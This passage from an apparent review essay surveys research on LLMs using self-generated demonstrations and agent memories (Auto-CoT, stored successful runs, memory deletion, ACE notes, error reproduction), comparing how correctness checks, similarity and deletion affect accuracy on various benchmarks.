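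Random questions surprisingly work better than similar ones. The model fails 128 problems without demonstrations. Similar examples leave 60 of these unsolved, while random ones leave 33. The overall accuracies imply that demonstrations also cause the model to fail some problems it had solved alone, about 43 with similar examples and 50 with random ones. The disadvantage of similar examples therefore comes entirely from problems the model already got wrong. In one case, the question is how long a chef needs to cook *the rest* of his potatoes. The model tends to calculate the time for all of them, so the most similar demonstrations contain the same misreading.

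On two other datasets, where people wrote the solutions, similar questions did better than random ones by 3.5 and 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues' method, Auto-CoT, therefore selects varied questions by sorting them into clusters and taking one from each, preferring short questions with short solutions. The model gets 52.3% of the questions wrong in one of eight MultiArith clusters, but that cluster can supply only one demonstration. Zhang and colleagues report that Auto-CoT matches or exceeds hand-written demonstrations on ten reasoning benchmarks.

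Agarwal et al. (2024) added a check on correctness. For questions with known answers, a model writes several solutions, and only those that reach the right answer become demonstrations. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), these prompts outperformed ordinary demonstrations over a wide range of prompt lengths. A variant needs only one attempt because it shows the model the correct answer and asks for an explanation.

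Other work used no human-written examples. In *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had models write demonstrations before answering, and the results were comparable to those from hand-written ones. *Auto-ICL* (Yang, Ma and Wei, 2023) reports that model-written examples and instructions outperform human-written ones.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

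A model-written solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so checking only the final answer can miss the error. Suppose a chef has cooked 4 of 8 potatoes, each takes 3 minutes, and the task is to find how long the rest will take. A model that mistakenly calculates the time already spent gets 4 × 3 = 12 minutes, which is also the right answer because four potatoes remain. The solution passes the check and becomes a demonstration. If the chef had cooked 7 of 9 potatoes, the same method would give 21 minutes, but the right answer would be 6.

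This happens more often when the right answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions, always gets those right, and guesses on the rest. With two possible answers, half the guesses pass, so a quarter of the accepted solutions are guesses. With four possible answers, the share is 14%. Few guesses would pass if the answer could be any number. In tasks with many steps, an agent can also make a bad decision, recover and succeed, and the whole run would pass the check, including the bad decision.

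### Agents that reuse successful runs

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), an agent based on GPT-4o-mini starts with 4 to 18 human-written examples. It attempts a series of training tasks and stores a record of each successful run. Before each later decision, it retrieves the 6 or 10 most similar examples. The three benchmarks are ALFWorld (household tasks), InterCode-SQL (database queries) and Wordcraft (combining elements to make new ones).

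| Examples available to the agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Human-written examples and all successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Most useful successful run for each training task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| The same, after also replacing weak collections | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On ALFWorld, storing successful runs helps about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scores 88% with the human-written examples alone. Most of the gain comes in the first 100 training tasks, after which the agent scores 84%. Another 3,400 tasks add only 5 points.

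To find the most useful runs, Sarukkai and colleagues build five collections in parallel and score each run by how often the agent succeeds after retrieving it. If the agent retrieves a run 15 times during tasks it solves and 5 times during tasks it fails, the run's score is 0.75. A run could get a high score just because the agent retrieves it for easy tasks. Comparing only runs of the same training task should reduce this bias, because the agent would tend to retrieve them for similar queries.

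On ALFWorld and Wordcraft, collections of the highest-scoring runs work better than collections of the lowest-scoring runs at every size. All of these runs had succeeded, so success alone doesn't make a run a good example. Sarukkai and colleagues note that some runs succeed despite decisions that would be bad to repeat.

The process can also amplify chance differences. Repeating it with the same tasks gives collections of noticeably different quality, partly because the first successful runs influence which strategies later runs use. The method in the last row of the table uses this variation by periodically replacing the worst of the five collections with a copy of the best.

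### Agents that store their mistakes

Sarukkai and colleagues never store failed runs, so their results don't show how much the check contributes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, vary the check on three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicts a safe path for a car, and the third identifies attacks on a network. Each agent starts with 100 or 180 stored cases and handles between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four similar cases for each task.

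The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent gets right. In the last two rows, the researchers compare every run with the known answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. In the two rows above those, a language model judges the runs.

| Rule for the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting cases, add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
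| Add runs the judge accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Same, and delete cases with poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add only correct runs | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Same, and delete cases with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Adding every run makes two of the agents clearly worse than adding none, but even a very imperfect check can help. In the hospital task, the judge accepts about 1,780 runs, but the agent gets only about 750 questions right, so at least 58% of the added runs are wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubles compared with the starting cases alone, perhaps because code that gives a wrong answer can still show how the database is organised. When every run is added, about 87% of the additions are wrong, which is too many.

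The strongest evidence that stored errors do harm comes from a further test on the driving agent. Xiong and colleagues keep the retrieved cases the same but replace the agent's stored path in each with the correct one, which improves performance immediately. If the agent stores every run or relies on the judge, the gap between the two versions then grows, as we would expect if errors spread from case to case. If it stores only correct runs, the gap closes, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent does slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

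Xiong and colleagues also find that the more closely a retrieved task resembles the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It is similar to contextual drag, except that the stored output answers a different query. Whether similarity helps or hurts therefore depends on the quality of the stored output.

Deletion depends on the same judgement of quality. The researchers delete a case if the agent has retrieved it several times and the average result was poor. When results are scored against known answers, deletion raises accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When the judge scores them, deletion raises accuracy by 0.7 points on hospital records but lowers it by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, because the judge's scores sometimes lead to useful cases being deleted.

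Even correct cases can be poor examples. When correctness is checked against known answers, deletion shrinks the hospital store from 1,012 cases to 784. The agent started with only 100 cases, so at least 128 of the 228 deleted cases must have passed the check, yet accuracy rises without them. Xiong and colleagues find that the deleted cases looked similar to new tasks but led to quite different outputs, so they gave the agent little guidance.

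Deleting cases that the agent rarely retrieves has little effect on accuracy, at most 1.5 points in any of the tests, and removes 60% to 85% of the store. Applying both deletion rules with known answers gives 42.9% on hospital records with only 248 cases. (The published formula deletes a case only if both rules apply, but the combined store is smaller than under either rule alone, so the experiment probably deleted cases that met either rule.)

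### Notes that lose their detail

An agent can also store general lessons from its runs, and the model may rewrite these notes after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no notes. The K/m bound covers the replacement of one example, but a full rewrite can change or remove all of the notes at once.

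That is a single case, so Zhang and colleagues also run a controlled comparison with their own system, ACE, which keeps its notes as separate entries. A language model studies each run and proposes lessons, and an ordinary program adds them to the notes and merges duplicates. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average of two measures of success on AppWorld is 53.3% without notes and 70.3% with ACE. If the model instead rewrites all the notes each time, the average is only 56.9%, so most of the gain comes from updating the notes incrementally.

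They do not stop the model from adding wrong lessons. On FiNER, a test of labeling items in financial reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 70.7% without notes. When ACE updates the notes after each test question, accuracy rises to 76.7% if the system is shown the correct answers and falls to 67.3% if it isn't. But on a set of financial calculations, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 78.5% without the answers, slightly more than with them. Three other models gain 1.1 to 3.9 points on FiNER without answers. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older system that rewrites its notes, lowers accuracy on FiNER for all four models when answers are unavailable.

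Zhang and colleagues also test ACE on FiNER by adding harmful lessons to its notes. Adding one at every fifth step lowers accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. Accuracy falls below the score without notes only when they add one at every step. The other lessons in this test come from verified answers, so the result may not hold for a system without them.

### Keeping records or rules

A false rule can outlive its own deletion. If an agent acts on the rule and stores a record of the run, the model may later infer the same rule from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They test several kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with three models and ten rounds of updates. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations:

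| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of its runs | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from its runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, plus temporary rules that it discards after each task | 59.9% |

In the last row, the system uses past results to choose, for each task, whether to give the agent the records directly or to write guidance from them. Wang and colleagues also compare versions that discard the guidance with versions that store it for later. Discarding it scores higher in all four settings, by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop for Llama-4-Scout, and by 3.3 and 6.7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

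This is good evidence against storing every rule, but it doesn't show that error reproduction is the cause. Storing every rule could also hurt because rules take up room in the prompt, or because a rule that was right for one task may be wrong for another. To look for the mechanism, Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most settings, rules from runs influenced by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. They acknowledge that this is only an association. Hard tasks, for example, could produce poor results for both the old rule and the new one.

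The advantage over keeping plain records also depends on the system's settings. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, the system scores 54.0% and plain records score 50.7%. But Wang and colleagues report eight other settings of three parameters, which all score below plain records, between 44.7% and 50.0%. On ALFWorld, all eight still beat plain records.

Filtering the rules gave mixed results. Having GPT-5.5 approve each rule before storage raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. For the system with temporary guidance, permanently adding approved rules lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. In a smaller test on 30 AppWorld tasks, the agent solved about 7 without rules, 12 with correct rules and 6 with deliberately wrong ones. The gain from correct rules is reasonable evidence that good rules help, but a difference of one task is too small to judge the harm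 from bad ones.

Developers can already build this kind of memory with commercial tools. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes Anthropic's memory tools, which let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist across conversations. The experiments in this section all use benchmarks, where a program usually checks whether the agent succeeded, but deployed agents often have no such check.

### What separates the gains from the declines

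The next table compares several of these cases. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, from the same model's baseline score. The baseline uses no demonstrations or notes, except in the two agent studies, where it uses only the starting examples.

| Case | Check on correctness | Original examples | Examples for each query | Deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT tests, similar questions | None | None | Most similar | None | +4 |
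| Auto-CoT tests, random questions | None | None | Random | None | +8 |
| Sarukkai and colleagues, successful runs | Task success | 4 to 18 at the start | Most similar | None | +4 to +16 |
| Xiong and colleagues, every run | None | 100 to 180 at the start | Most similar | None | −8 to 0 |
| Xiong and colleagues, correct runs | Known answer | 100 to 180 at the start | Most similar | None | +3 to +22 |
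| Xiong and colleagues, correct runs with deletion | Known answer | 100 to 180 at the start | Most similar | Poor past results | +7 to +26 |
| ACE on FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1, no answers | None | None | All notes | Duplicates | −3 |

These studies use different models, tasks and baselines, so only comparisons within a study can isolate the effect of one feature.

The evidence is strongest for using an external check. Xiong and colleagues varied the check directly, and their test with corrected paths shows that the errors themselves do harm. But a check doesn't have to exclude failures. The plain records in Wang and colleagues' experiment include failed runs and still raise average success by 13 points. The records also give each run's outcome, which may help the agent avoid repeating a failure.

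Experiments have also varied how similar the examples are to the query, with opposite results. Kim and colleagues get higher accuracy when they give GPT-J the query before it writes the examples than when they give it only the label. In the Auto-CoT tests, similar questions lead to lower accuracy than random ones when the model writes the solutions, but higher accuracy when people write them. The two Auto-CoT results come from different datasets, but they fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents follow similar cases more closely. Similarity is therefore most dangerous when the model makes the same mistake on a group of related questions.

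Deletion works in Xiong and colleagues' experiments when the evaluator is reliable. They use the same evaluator to add and delete cases, so they don't show whether careful deletion could fix a store that was initially filled without checks. Wang and colleagues test an agent that regularly prunes its least successful rules, and it beats an agent that keeps all its rules in only two of nine settings. The two agents also write and retrieve rules differently, so pruning may not explain the results.

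None of these studies isolates the effect of retaining original examples. Xiong and colleagues start every version of an agent with the same cases, so those cases can't explain why the versions diverge. In Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld collection, the 18 human-written examples would be about 0.6% of the total if 85% of the training runs succeeded. Fu and colleagues' proof requires around 90% original data even in a mild case, but it assumes that nobody checks the model's labels. Sarukkai and colleagues' procedure for selecting the most useful runs may even remove the human-written examples, since the published algorithm starts with an empty collection and adds only runs from training tasks. Success rates don't fall under this procedure, but the benefit of selecting better runs could offset a loss from removing those examples. A direct test would reserve the same number of places in every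 prompt for original examples, vary that number between experiments, and run each experiment with and without a check on the agent's own runs.
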